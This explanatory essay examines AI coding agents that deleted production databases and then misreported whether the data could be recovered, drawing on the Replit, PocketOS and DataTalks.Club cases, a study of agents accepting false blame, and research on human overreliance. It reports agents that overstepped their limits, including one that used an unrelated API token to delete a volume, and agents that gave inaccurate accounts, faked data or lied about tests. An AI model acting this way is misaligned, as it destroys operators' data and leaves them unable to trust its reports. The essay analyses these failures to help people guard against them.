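A few days after the Replit deletion, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argued in *Do not yell at the language model* that a model has to adopt the manner of some kind of person to write plausible text. In his account, training gives it the manner of a cheerful, competent assistant, but the conversation can change that. The model's earlier messages strongly influence its next one, so a visible mistake moves it towards the manner of an incompetent assistant and makes further mistakes more likely. Forcing it to dwell on the mistake strengthens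 this effect. Goedecke inferred from Lemkin's posts that Lemkin kept pressing the Replit agent until it admitted to making everything up, and noted that Lemkin had it write an apology to Replit's support staff. Goedecke recommended correcting the model briefly and moving on, starting a new conversation, or going back and editing the message that came before the mistake.

If Goedecke is right, an accusation could push a model towards saying that lost data can't be recovered. In ordinary writing, long and abject apologies tend to follow harm that nobody can undo, so a model that has begun to write one may continue with "permanent" or "irreversible" because those words fit. The Gemini agent wrote of its "gross incompetence" shortly before it called the loss irreversible. The agent in the report about the C: drive wrote of infinite shame, regret and guilt and described the deletion as permanent,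 although its next paragraph explained how to attempt a recovery.

Goedecke's post contains no experiment, and users' experiences conflict. One commenter on frontpage found that GPT-4o did better work after insults, while Claude Opus responded better to calm explanation. The spiral can also happen without an angry user. Another commenter quoted a series of increasingly desperate apologies from Gemini and said they appeared even when the user had entered nothing after the first request. This fits Goedecke's point that a model's own words influence what it writes next.

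*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) measured how readily agents accept undeserved blame, using 365 tasks in six areas of work. In every scored run, the agent's work was correct before the accusation arrived. The agent had either just done and verified the work itself or taken over earlier work with saved records. Then an accusation appeared in a message, a file or some other part of the workspace, blaming the work for a later failure. The agent had no access to the facts that would have refuted the accusation, which might be on another company's control panel, for example. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

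In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a fault. No replacement certificate exists, so removing the current one would cut off secure connections to the site. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and removed the certificate anyway, while three other models kept it and asked the provider to check.

The researchers tested 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read each transcript and judged whether the agent had accepted the blame. Its judgments matched human experts' in 85% of the runs the researchers audited. To measure damage, the researchers replayed a fixed set of events, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website, on the system as the agent had left it. Results varied widely among seven of the models.

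| Model | Accepted the false accusation, at least partly | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

The agents that Mao and colleagues tested faced charges about work that was in order. Weaker models mostly confessed and then acted on the confession. Stronger models confessed less, and when they did damage, they had often already found and cited the evidence that the work was right. In the same way, an agent that has seen a listing of good backups could still agree with an operator who insists that everything is gone. Mao and colleagues did not test this, since nobody asked their agents whether deleted data could be restored. But an agent is in a similar position after a deletion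 when recovery depends on a copy that the provider holds and the agent cannot see from its account.

The study only partly supports Goedecke. False accusations clearly led many agents to confess, but messages from someone in authority caused more damage than any other kind of pressure, including messages that gave the agent a negative picture of itself, which are closest to what he describes. This does not refute him, because damage is a different measure from further false statements. It does suggest that a calm instruction from a senior manager can be at least as risky as a furious one from a user.

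Agents resisted the accusation with evidence 7 percentage points less often when they had just done the work themselves than when they had taken over earlier work with saved records. Average damage was about the same, though slightly lower when they had done the work themselves. This suggests that a handover doesn't necessarily make an agent easier to mislead if accurate records come with it. The researchers made sure the records were accurate, so the comparison doesn't measure what happens when an agent inherits a summary that leaves something out.

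How often a model falsely confessed depended partly on its instructions and its harness, the software around it. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted false blame in 41% of runs in Claude Code and 55% in Hermes, another harness. The researchers also added a written rule requiring the agent to have new evidence, checkable in the workspace, before reversing verified work. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses, the rule lowered the rate of false confessions from 39% to 17% and the share of runs with damage from 42% to 13%.

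### Deception or confabulation

SaaStr called it deception when the Replit agent wrongly said that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin repeatedly described the agent as lying. That would mean the agent knew the rollback would work and said otherwise to hide its mistake. It may instead have had no information about the rollback and produced a plausible answer.

Commenters on frontpage disagreed over whether a language model can have the goals and beliefs it would need to intend to deceive. An operator doesn't need to settle this, because the two explanations predict different things about an agent's record.

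Before making the false claim, a deceptive agent would have had information showing that the data could be recovered. Its transcript might contain a tool result listing a usable checkpoint. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text users may not see, and the agent might note there that a rollback would work and then decide to deny it. If the agent was confabulating, the record would contain no such evidence.

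A deceptive agent's claims should also change with its interests. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same evidence about a deletion twice, once with a transcript showing that it ran the command and once with a transcript showing that a colleague did. An agent that is only filling a gap in its knowledge should give roughly the same answer about recovery both times, while one that is protecting itself should play down the loss it caused. A difference alone would not prove deception, because an agent apologizing for the loss might exaggerate it instead.

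The Replit agent admitted the deletion and said that it had destroyed every version of the database. This overstated the loss, which doesn't fit a cover-up. An agent hiding damage would be expected to understate it, for example by saying that a quick rollback would fix everything, which would have been true and made the agent look better. The Gemini agent and the agent on the C: drive also described their damage in the worst available terms.

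Nothing published from Lemkin's session shows the Replit agent considering a motive for overstating or understating the loss. It could have had reasons to overstate it. A rollback would have discarded the agent's later work, and a commenter on frontpage called the distress in such confessions "unintentionally manipulative", because it draws sympathy. But if the theory of deception allows motives for both overstating and understating the loss, it doesn't predict either one.

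The Replit agent may still have been deceptive about other things. WinBuzzer reports that it also created fake data and lied about its tests. Those falsehoods made its work look better, as we would expect from deception, although an agent can also report a false success without knowing that it is false. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the same agent could deceive a user about tests and confabulate about backups.

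An agent's admission that it lied adds little evidence that it did. A person who confesses to a lie is usually remembering what they knew at the time. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Beyond bullshit*, argue that a morally serious apology takes linguistic agency to perform and moral agency to matter, and it is doubtful that a chatbot has either. In the experiment with false accusations, several models accepted blame for faults they had not caused in 40% or more of runs, so an accused agent may well confess to a lie it never told.

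A model might also agree with an operator who writes "you've destroyed everything, haven't you?" even though something in its internal workings marks the statement as false. Mao and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Manav Pandey, *LLMs know they're wrong and agree anyway*, for the finding that models can register a user's claim as false and still agree with it. This fits neither of the other explanations well, because the model would be doing more than filling a gap in its knowledge, and its answer would make the mistake look worse rather than hide it. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity while it answers to detect this, and users of commercial agents cannot do that.

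No public deletion case includes the evidence needed to show that an agent deceived its user about recovery. The AI Incident Database links to what it calls a purported record of Gupta's full session, which is more than is available for most cases, but the published quotations contain no sign that the agent knew where the files were. In the Replit case, the missing documentation and the exaggerated loss both favour confabulation over deception. The complete transcript, including any reasoning the agent wrote before it answered, could change that judgment.

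## Why a claim can be wrong even after the agent has checked

Requiring agents to check before they answered would probably have prevented some of the errors described so far. Others could still happen, because a check shows only what the agent's account, tools and documentation expose.

Suppose the shop's agent deletes the orders table, then lists the backups and finds none. It reads the provider's page on deletion, which describes the deletion as permanent, and tells the operator that the orders are gone. The agent has evidence from two sources, but its claim is still false if the provider has a copy in off-site storage. In early 2026, two organisations lost production databases to agents, and both times the provider restored data that the customer could no longer see.

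### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), a post on X. On Friday 24 April, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers try out changes. The agent found a mismatch in its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data.

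To do this, the agent needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single *volumeDelete* request, with no confirmation step, for the volume that held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

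When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume through the API would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. It could probably have found out, because Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* lists one query for a project's volumes and another for a "volume instance", defined as a volume in a specific environment. That distinction suggests that one volume can belong to several environments. The agent's explanation may be a plausible reconstruction, but it fits what happened.

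The agent also called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", in a statement that Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* quotes at length. Crane had asked the agent for its reasons, not whether the data could be recovered. The agent was comparing the deletion with the "destructive/irreversible" Git commands that its instructions prohibited, so it may have taken the word from there. Still, a founder whose database has just been deleted is likely to read "irreversible" as a statement about his data, which would make it a false report of loss.

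The published statement doesn't show the agent looking for copies. If the agent had looked, it would probably have reached the same conclusion with better evidence. Railway's API page stated that deleting a volume would "permanently delete the volume and all its data", and its backup page warned that wiping a volume deletes the backups too. The backups also appeared to be unavailable in Railway's interface. Crane cited the backup page's warning and concluded that the recent backups were gone. He got his customers working again with the newest copy he could restore, which was three months old.

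Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers can schedule backups, which appear in the dashboard. Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, whether or not the customer has scheduled any. The agent's request set off a cascading delete, which also removed records attached to the volume and made the backups "look unavailable in the UI". What the UI showed was therefore poor evidence of whether the backups still existed.

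Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, in a post that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces. Abdelwahab does not say whether Railway used an off-site copy or the customer's own backups, which may have survived after their entries disappeared.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Crane thought that either the answer was no and Railway was working out how to tell him, or Railway had no means of recovery and was scrambling to build one. Both guesses were reasonable, but the first was wrong. Tom's Hardware reports that early contacts with Railway had indicated that neither the database nor the backups could be recovered, but Crane's own post says Railway would not give a yes or a no. If Crane is right, Railway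 was abstaining, which was more accurate than saying "irreversible" but of little use to Crane, whose customers had drivers arriving to collect cars.

### One deletion, two rules

Until that week, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the dashboard, but no time to undo one made by calling *volumeDelete* through the API. An agent could therefore read Railway's page on volumes, find the 48-hour window and promise the operator an undo that did not exist for the command it had just run.

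Railway then gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay. In sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply on Railway's behalf says the company changed the API request itself because dashboard deletions already had the delay. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting the backups, which should keep them available for as long as the volume can be restored. A model that learned about Railway from news of the PocketOS case may still tell operators that API deletions take effect at once, which is no longer true.

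Railway's *Changelog #0288*, which announced the change, describes the old API deletion as immediate, "with no recovery path". Railway had already recovered PocketOS's data from such a deletion when it published this. The statement makes sense if it means that customers could not undo an API deletion themselves, since Railway's staff were able to recover from one at least once. An agent that takes "cannot be undone" to mean "cannot be recovered" will report data as lost when the provider's staff could still recover it, even though the rule it relied on is correct.

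People make the same inference. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer, antjanlaban, used the same API request and deleted the wrong one of two volumes. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the customer asked Railway whether recovery was possible, adding that even "a block-level snapshot or backup from your infrastructure" would do. An employee replied that the request "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period", quoted the API documentation, and explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

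That answered the customer's question about the grace period. The customer had also asked about copies in Railway's own infrastructure, and the reply did not mention any, although Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway keeps off-site backups for all customers. The employee may have looked for copies and found none, or may have relied on the documentation. Railway's software later closed the thread for inactivity. It is not known whether anyone could have restored the volume. The PocketOS recovery makes that more likely than the reply suggested, but an off-site copy might have been too old or might not have included that volume.

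Railway's documentation does not reflect its current practice. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a Railway guide whose sample commands are dated July 2026, states that if someone deletes a project or volume, "only the offsite logical dumps survive", meaning exports that customers make for themselves. This is good advice for customers planning ahead, who should not count on a provider's emergency copies. But it is a poor basis for telling a customer who has already lost a volume that nothing can be done, because Railway's staff may still have a copy.

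### A snapshot the console did not show

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), he describes losing its course platform, along with two and a half years of homework and projects, on the night of 26 February. He was using Claude Code to set up a different website on Amazon Web Services (AWS).

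The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers and left this file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create everything again. He noticed, stopped it, and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.

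The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev did not notice. It then proposed *terraform destroy*, a command that removes everything listed in the state file, because Terraform should remove what Terraform had made. This would have been sound with the duplicates' own state file, but the old file listed the live platform, so the command deleted that platform, including its database, network and servers. Fortune (2026) also reported the case and traced it to the setup mistake on the new laptop.

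When Grigorev asked where the database was, the agent correctly answered that it had been deleted. His account quotes nothing from the agent about backups, and he searched for copies himself. AWS made a snapshot every night at 2 a.m. At about 11 p.m. he opened the console, the web page where customers manage their AWS services, and found no snapshots. The console's event log showed that AWS had created one at 2 a.m., but nothing opened when he clicked on the entry. He concluded that the backup might have been deleted or might not be visible, and an agent with the same evidence could not have given a better answer.

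Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS replied in about 40 minutes. It confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots, but it had also found a snapshot on its side that he could not see. Both statements can be true if "deleted" means that AWS had removed the snapshots from his account, though they look contradictory to a customer. After a phone call, AWS passed the case to an internal team, which restored the snapshot to his console 24 hours after the deletion. The database's course-answer table alone had 1,943,200 rows.

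Grigorev writes that AWS restored everything, but does not say when the recovered snapshot was made. If it was the 2 a.m. snapshot, it would not by itself have contained homework submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion.

A copy held by the provider helps only if the provider agrees to use it. After the main tables of a live application turned up empty, pernorrgren checked the volume's Backups panel on Railway and saw that nobody had ever set up backups. In September 2026, in *Volume data loss*, pernorrgren asked Railway whether it held any copy "not visible in my own dashboard". Railway's support bot found the volume intact but replied that this kind of recovery was "not something we are able to provide". That could mean that no copy exists, or that Railway does not use its disaster backups for data lost inside a working volume. The result was the same for this customer, but an agent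 should report the reply as a refusal to restore, because somebody with authority at the provider can sometimes reverse a refusal.

### How much an empty listing proves

How much an empty listing should change an agent's answer depends on how often the listing would show a copy if one existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has good reason to put the probability of a usable copy at 0.7 before it looks. The listing shows an existing copy 60% of the time and never shows one that does not exist. The agent runs the command, and it returns nothing.

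Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that a backup copy exists, and a 0.4 probability that the agent's listing misses it if it does. The listing can then come back empty because it missed a copy, with a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, or because no copy exists, with a probability of 0.3. The total probability of an empty listing is 0.58, so the probability that a copy exists after an empty listing is 0.28/0.58, or about 48%. "Unknown" is the right answer here, because "there is no backup" would be wrong nearly half the time.

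If a listing shows 95% of existing copies, the probability that a copy exists but isn't listed falls to 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The probability that a copy exists when the listing shows none is then 0.035/0.335, or about 10%. An agent could fairly say that a copy is unlikely, although most operators who had lost a production database would still write to the provider.

If the probability that a copy exists is *p* before the check, and the check detects a share *s* of existing copies, then the probability that a copy exists after an empty result is *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*).

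A listing that normally works well may be nearly useless after a deletion, because the deletion can clear the list too. If a deletion request removes the entries whether or not the copies survive, *s* is zero and the probability stays at 70%. Something close to this seems to have happened to PocketOS. Running the same command again would not help, since it would fail for the same reason.

A different kind of check does help. If the provider's staff would find an existing copy 95% of the time, whether or not the listing had missed it, a "no" from them would lower the chance that a copy exists from 48% to about 4%. The result also depends on the agent's starting estimate. An agent that knew the provider kept off-site copies of almost everything might start at 95%, and the weaker listing would then lower that only to 88%. An agent will rarely have real figures, but it can at least consider whether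 the deletion could have emptied the list it is reading.

### Listed backups that cannot restore the data

Listings can also make data seem more available than it is. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, from August 2026, alfer-svg complained to Railway that a volume of about 199 MB no longer appeared in the dashboard but was still listed by the command line and the API. The customer had tried several ways to delete it, and each time Railway's software reported success but the volume stayed on the list. Railway's bot explained that one of the attempts had worked and that Railway would erase the volume after a 48-hour wait, on 18 August at about 16:35 UTC.

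This customer wanted the data deleted. If they had wanted it back, the dashboard would have made it look lost while it could still be recovered, and the command-line listing would have shown the volume without making clear that it had less than two days left. An agent that reported "the volume is still there" on the 17th would have been right, but the operator might have waited until the 19th to restore it, which could have been too late.

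A listed copy can fail for several other reasons, and GitLab's outage of January 2017 illustrates most of them. The simplest is that the backup may be empty. GitLab's nightly backup job used pg_dump, a program that exports a PostgreSQL database to a file. GitLab's software chose the pg_dump version by looking for database files on the same machine. The job ran on a server without any, so the software defaulted to version 9.2. The database was version 9.6, so pg_dump stopped with an error every night. GitLab later found that the receiving mail server had rejected the emails reporting these failures because they lacked the right authentication.

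During the outage, GitLab's engineers wrote in their running notes that the backups seemed to be "producing files only a few bytes in size" (GitLab, 2017). Such a file has a normal name and a recent date, so an agent that listed only names would report a backup. Reading the sizes would lead it to suspect a failure, but sizes can also mislead. Railway's backups store only what has changed, so a tiny one can be healthy, and Railway warns that the sizes in its dashboard may be a couple of hours out of date.

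A backup can also be too old, or start too late, to include the lost data. Railway's point-in-time recovery can return a database to any moment within a window of roughly four weeks, but the window starts only with the first full copy made after a customer turns the feature on. An agent that sees the feature is on also needs to know when the customer turned it on before promising to recover last Tuesday's data.

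Incomplete copies are harder to spot because most of the data look right. The copy GitLab used came from its staging environment, where the loading procedure deliberately removed all webhooks, the settings that make GitLab notify other programs of changes. The engineers had to recover the webhooks from the original snapshot in a separate step. It would therefore have been wrong to say either that the staging copy had everything or that the webhooks were lost.

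Some copies are intact but hard or impossible to use. They may be encrypted with a key that nobody has kept, or depend on an earlier backup that is damaged. Railway can restore a volume backup only into the same project and environment, which is a problem if someone has deleted the project. GitLab's copy was usable, but it was on slow disks, so copying the data back took around 18 hours.

Finally, a deletion can also remove the copies, as Railway's documentation warns about wiped volumes. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after replacing a database volume by accident. The reply said that if the customer had deleted the old volume, there was a 48-hour grace period and an emailed link to restore it, but that recovery was unlikely if the customer had wiped it. In either case, the operator may see an empty database. GitLab lost its replica differently,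 when its engineers emptied the secondary server to repair it, shortly before one of them emptied the primary by mistake.

GitLab had not tested restores regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. Backup systems still fail, and TV4's programme director blamed one for the loss of a finished season of a show. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, the raw footage survived, so the producers can rebuild the season, but the broadcast has moved from November to 2027.

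### What each check allows an agent to say

For the shop's lost orders, an agent could report the result of each check like this.

| What the agent did | If the result is good | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Read the documentation | "This service can make daily backups. I haven't checked whether ours were on." | "The provider offers customers no way to undo this deletion." |
| Listed the copies | "The list shows a 2 GB copy from last night. I haven't opened it." | "Our account shows no copies. The deletion may have cleared the list." |
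| Opened a copy | "Last night's copy contains orders up to 01:58." | "Last night's file is empty. I haven't checked older ones." |
| Restored a copy elsewhere | "The copy loaded in 25 minutes and has 41,200 orders." | "This copy failed to load, with this error." |
| Asked the provider | "Support has found a snapshot and is trying to restore it." | "Support searched its own storage, including off-site copies, and found none." |

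A bad result in any of the first four rows does not justify saying that the data are lost. A bad result in the last row nearly does, if the provider really searched. The reply to antjanlaban came from an employee, but it quoted the documentation, so as far as the thread shows, it is no stronger evidence than the first row. To get stronger evidence, an agent should ask whether the provider holds any copy outside the customer's account, and then report what the staff say they searched.

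Even after a successful restore, only the parts of the data that someone has checked are known to be intact. Since the incident, Grigorev's system has built a new database from the latest backup every night and counted the rows in one table of email records. This shows that the backup loads and the table is readable, but it would not reveal if half the course answers were missing. Railway recommends comparing row counts for every table with the live database and looking at some recent rows. After a deletion there may be no live database to compare with, so the agent needs counts from before the loss, or an operator who knows roughly how many orders the shop had.

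The test must not put other copies at risk either. Restoring an older volume backup on Railway removes any newer backups, according to its Postgres guide, but its backup page states that they stay on the previous volume, which Railway keeps. An agent that has read only the backup page could start a restore believing it is harmless. Until someone has settled which page is right, an agent should tell the operator about the conflict and, if there is an exported copy, restore that into a scratch database instead.

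## What false claims do to people handling an incident

An operator usually has to act on the agent's answer before anyone has tested a restore. The harm from a false answer depends on what the operator would otherwise have done.

### From discovery to the first notice

In the shop's case, the agent deleted the orders table at 15:00, and the last nightly copy was from 02:00. The operator noticed the blank order page at 15:20 and asked the agent how bad it was. If the agent replies that there is a backup and nothing is lost, the operator may finish a meeting before looking into it. The operator may also see no reason to hurry if the agent replies that the orders are gone for good.

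The operator's next job is to stop the loss from getting worse by cutting off the agent's access, pausing the shop's software so that it stops writing to the disk, and suspending any job that deletes old copies. Pausing the shop costs sales, and an operator who has been wrongly told that the data are gone is unlikely to do it. New orders may then overwrite deleted files that recovery software could still have read. An operator who has been wrongly told that last night's copy is good may wipe the damaged volume and start again, which on Railway would also delete the volume's backups.

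Careless repairs can also destroy data. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) describes an agent that had to recover data from a damaged SQLite database. The agent opened the only copy of the database before copying the write-ahead log, a separate file that holds recent changes, which altered the evidence it was supposed to recover. A person who wrongly believes that a second copy exists has little reason to be more careful than the agent was.

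The operator then works out what is missing and where copies might be. A false report that the data can't be recovered can make the operator stop looking, although Lemkin tried the rollback anyway. If the provider keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, an operator who believes the agent on Tuesday and learns of the grace period on Friday is too late to restore the volume.

Delay doesn't always matter this much. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) tested up to 21 mistakes on each of four database programs. The share of data researchers could recover was the same whether they noticed the mistake immediately or after ten minutes, because nothing in their setup expired. A backup file on the shop's own server will probably still be there tomorrow, so the operator should first ask about copies that will expire.

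People who are wrongly told their data is lost start rebuilding it immediately, as PocketOS did by hand while Railway was still looking for a copy. A rebuild can interfere with a later restore. If the operator creates a new orders table and starts filling it, rolling the database back will erase that work, and merging the old and new tables may produce two orders with the same number. A false assurance that the data can be recovered delays contacting the provider. For example, an operator might spend the evening trying to load a copy that turns out to be empty, then write to the provider the next morning with fewer hours left.

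Finally, a false claim can affect what the shop tells its customers. If the shop is wrongly told that the orders are lost, it may ask everyone to order again. If the restore then works, some customers will have two orders, and the shop may ship and charge for both. If the shop is wrongly told that the orders can be recovered, it may tell customers that they don't need to do anything, and they may delete the confirmation emails it could have used to rebuild the missing thirteen hours of orders.

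An agent may also draft the notice to customers. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI assistant in a security team, cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors, but a model's help could save analysts effort and make their own summaries read better. Without an analyst's review, an agent's unsupported claim that data is "permanently lost" could easily reach every customer.

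Announcing that everything is back to normal after a successful restore can also be premature. In the database experiment, one mistake created a superuser, an account with full control. On two of the programs, MySQL and MariaDB, the researchers' restore brought back all the records they were tracking but left that account in place.

### Two decisions with numbers

Suppose rebuilding the shop's orders from emails and payment records would take 40 hours, and trying a restore would take one hour. If the restore works with probability *p*, trying it first takes 1 + 40(1 − *p*) hours on average, which saves time whenever *p* is above 1/40, or 2.5%. At a 10% chance of success, it saves three hours on average, and at 50% it saves nineteen.

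If an agent says only that recovery is "impossible", the operator should seldom give up, because giving up makes sense only when the chance of success is below 2.5%. For an operator who would have guessed 50% before asking, the answer lowers the chance that far only if the agent is at least 39 times as likely to say "impossible" when the data are unrecoverable as when they are recoverable. An agent that has searched the account and heard from the provider might be that reliable. An agent that has checked nothing would probably give much the same answer in either case, so the operator should still think the chance is close to 50%.

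The calculation assumes that a successful restore makes the whole rebuild unnecessary. If restoring would save only half the work, the threshold doubles to 5%. It also assumes that a failed attempt does no damage, which is one reason to restore into a separate location. If every hour offline is expensive, one person can try the restore while another starts rebuilding in a different database.

In the second decision, the operator wants to wipe the damaged volume, and the agent has said, perhaps falsely, that a backup exists. If there is no backup, wiping the volume will destroy 200 hours of work. Opening the backup to check takes 15 minutes. If the probability that the backup is missing is *q*, skipping the check loses 200*q* hours on average, so checking saves time on average once *q* exceeds 0.25/200, which is 0.125%, or one in 800. A check that caught only half of all missing backups would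 still save time on average if *q* were above 0.25%.

These thresholds are low because checking takes little time relative to the possible loss. Even if an agent's claims were right 95% of the time, the 5% chance of error would justify the hour in the first case and the 15 minutes in the second.

### The agent as a witness

Operators are tempted to believe the agent because it has the command history and answers within seconds. Crane, by contrast, waited more than 30 hours without hearing from Railway whether the data could be recovered. The agent's account of the deletion is also often accurate, as it was on Replit. An operator who has just checked that account and found it correct will naturally trust the agent's next answer more, although the agent may have no evidence for it.

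In *Remediation*, written after the Replit and Gemini deletions, the software engineer Jack Vanlightly argues that an agent that has caused damage may be a poor choice to repair it. He points out that the Gemini agent's picture of the folders no longer matched the disk. The same fault would also spoil the repair, so he was not sure he would want such an agent to attempt one. He suggests relying on logs, earlier versions of data and read-only backups that do not depend on the agent, and sometimes leaving the repair to people.

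His argument fits the Gemini case well, even though his explanation of how the files disappeared is disputed. It fits the Replit case less well. Nothing published shows that the Replit agent was wrong about the state of the database after the deletion, and its false claim was about the rollback feature, which it had no documentation for. Starting a new session would remove a mistaken belief about which folders exist, but it would not give the agent the missing documentation.

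Vanlightly makes a stronger case for keeping logs and backups outside the agent than for keeping the agent out of the investigation. An agent with read-only access can list snapshots and compare file sizes faster than a tired operator can, and it cannot delete anything else. The operator can then read the listings directly.

The harness's log is better evidence of the deletion than the agent's account. If the harness records everything, the log shows which command ran, when, under which login and what it returned. For a deleted volume, the log may contain the volume's identifier, which the provider's staff can use to look for a copy, and the time of the request, which the operator can use to work out when any grace period ends. The log may not prove that the deletion took effect, since a system can accept a request and later discard it. If the operator asks the agent for the exact command,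 its time and its output, they can check the answer against the log.

The log can't show what the provider retains unless somebody asked the provider during the session. The destructive command doesn't show whether the data can be recovered either. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, 68 of 80 test runs without the vendors' minimum recovery arrangements ended in permanent loss of the tracked data. The same mistakes caused no permanent loss when those arrangements were in place. The two groups differed in the preparation before the mistake, so nobody could have told them apart by reading only the destructive commands. The researchers caution that the absence of permanent loss shows only that the vendors' instructions work, because they made each backup just before the mistake and changed nothing in between.

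### How readily people accept a confident answer

Several recent experiments measure how people respond to a model's wording, though none involved lost data. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Each person saw hard geography questions with the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up, which is much like the operator's choice.

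On average, participants relied on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time, and on plain ones, such as "The answer is", even more often. Hedged answers made them more cautious, but less so in Japanese than in English. The wordings came from models released in 2024. A wrong trivia answer also does little harm, so people with a database at stake might look things up more often. Still, people may believe an agent that writes "Rollback is not supported", even without a word like "definitely".

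In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models gave about 75% of their wrong answers without hedging. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge is a useful warning, but an answer without one is still often wrong.

The same study tested questions that left out something the model needed to know. Operators who ask "Can we get it back?" often leave out which data they mean or from what time. When the models tried to answer such questions, they were wrong 52% of the time, and they stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of 471 answers.

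More detail in the agent's message can help. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 UK adults recordings of a puzzle in which a person tells a model which pieces to place. Each participant saw one of five versions. In most versions, participants could not see the board and had to judge each move from the model's message, much as an operator judges a backup they cannot see. The model had placed the right piece about 36% of the time.

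| What participants saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The description, with hedges where the model was least certain | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

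People who saw only the original message could not tell correct moves from wrong ones. Adding an exact description of the piece made them 21 percentage points less likely to accept wrong moves and hardly affected how often they accepted correct ones. A claim about whether data can be recovered could include similar detail, such as the time and size of the copy.

Hedges helped most when the researchers used their knowledge of which moves were wrong to place them, and an agent doesn't have that knowledge. When hedges were placed according to the model's own uncertainty, they were often attached to correct moves, and acceptance of those moves fell from 87% to 49%. An agent that adds "this may not be recoverable" to every answer could similarly discourage an operator from using a good backup. Participants only rated recordings, so the study doesn't show how they would behave after losing something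 of their own.

### Expertise and time pressure

Operators are often experts and often have to decide quickly. The best evidence on how expertise and time pressure affect people's response to automated advice comes from medical research on automation bias, the tendency to accept such advice and disregard information that contradicts it.

*Augmentation or erosion* reviews an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. People may come to trust an agent in the same way if it works well for a week before it deletes a table.

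Training does not remove the problem. A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six invented cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy and the group with error-free advice scored 85%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

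Warnings about particular answers may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians' reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other half. This method may not work for lost data, because three models that have never seen the backups could all make the same wrong guess.

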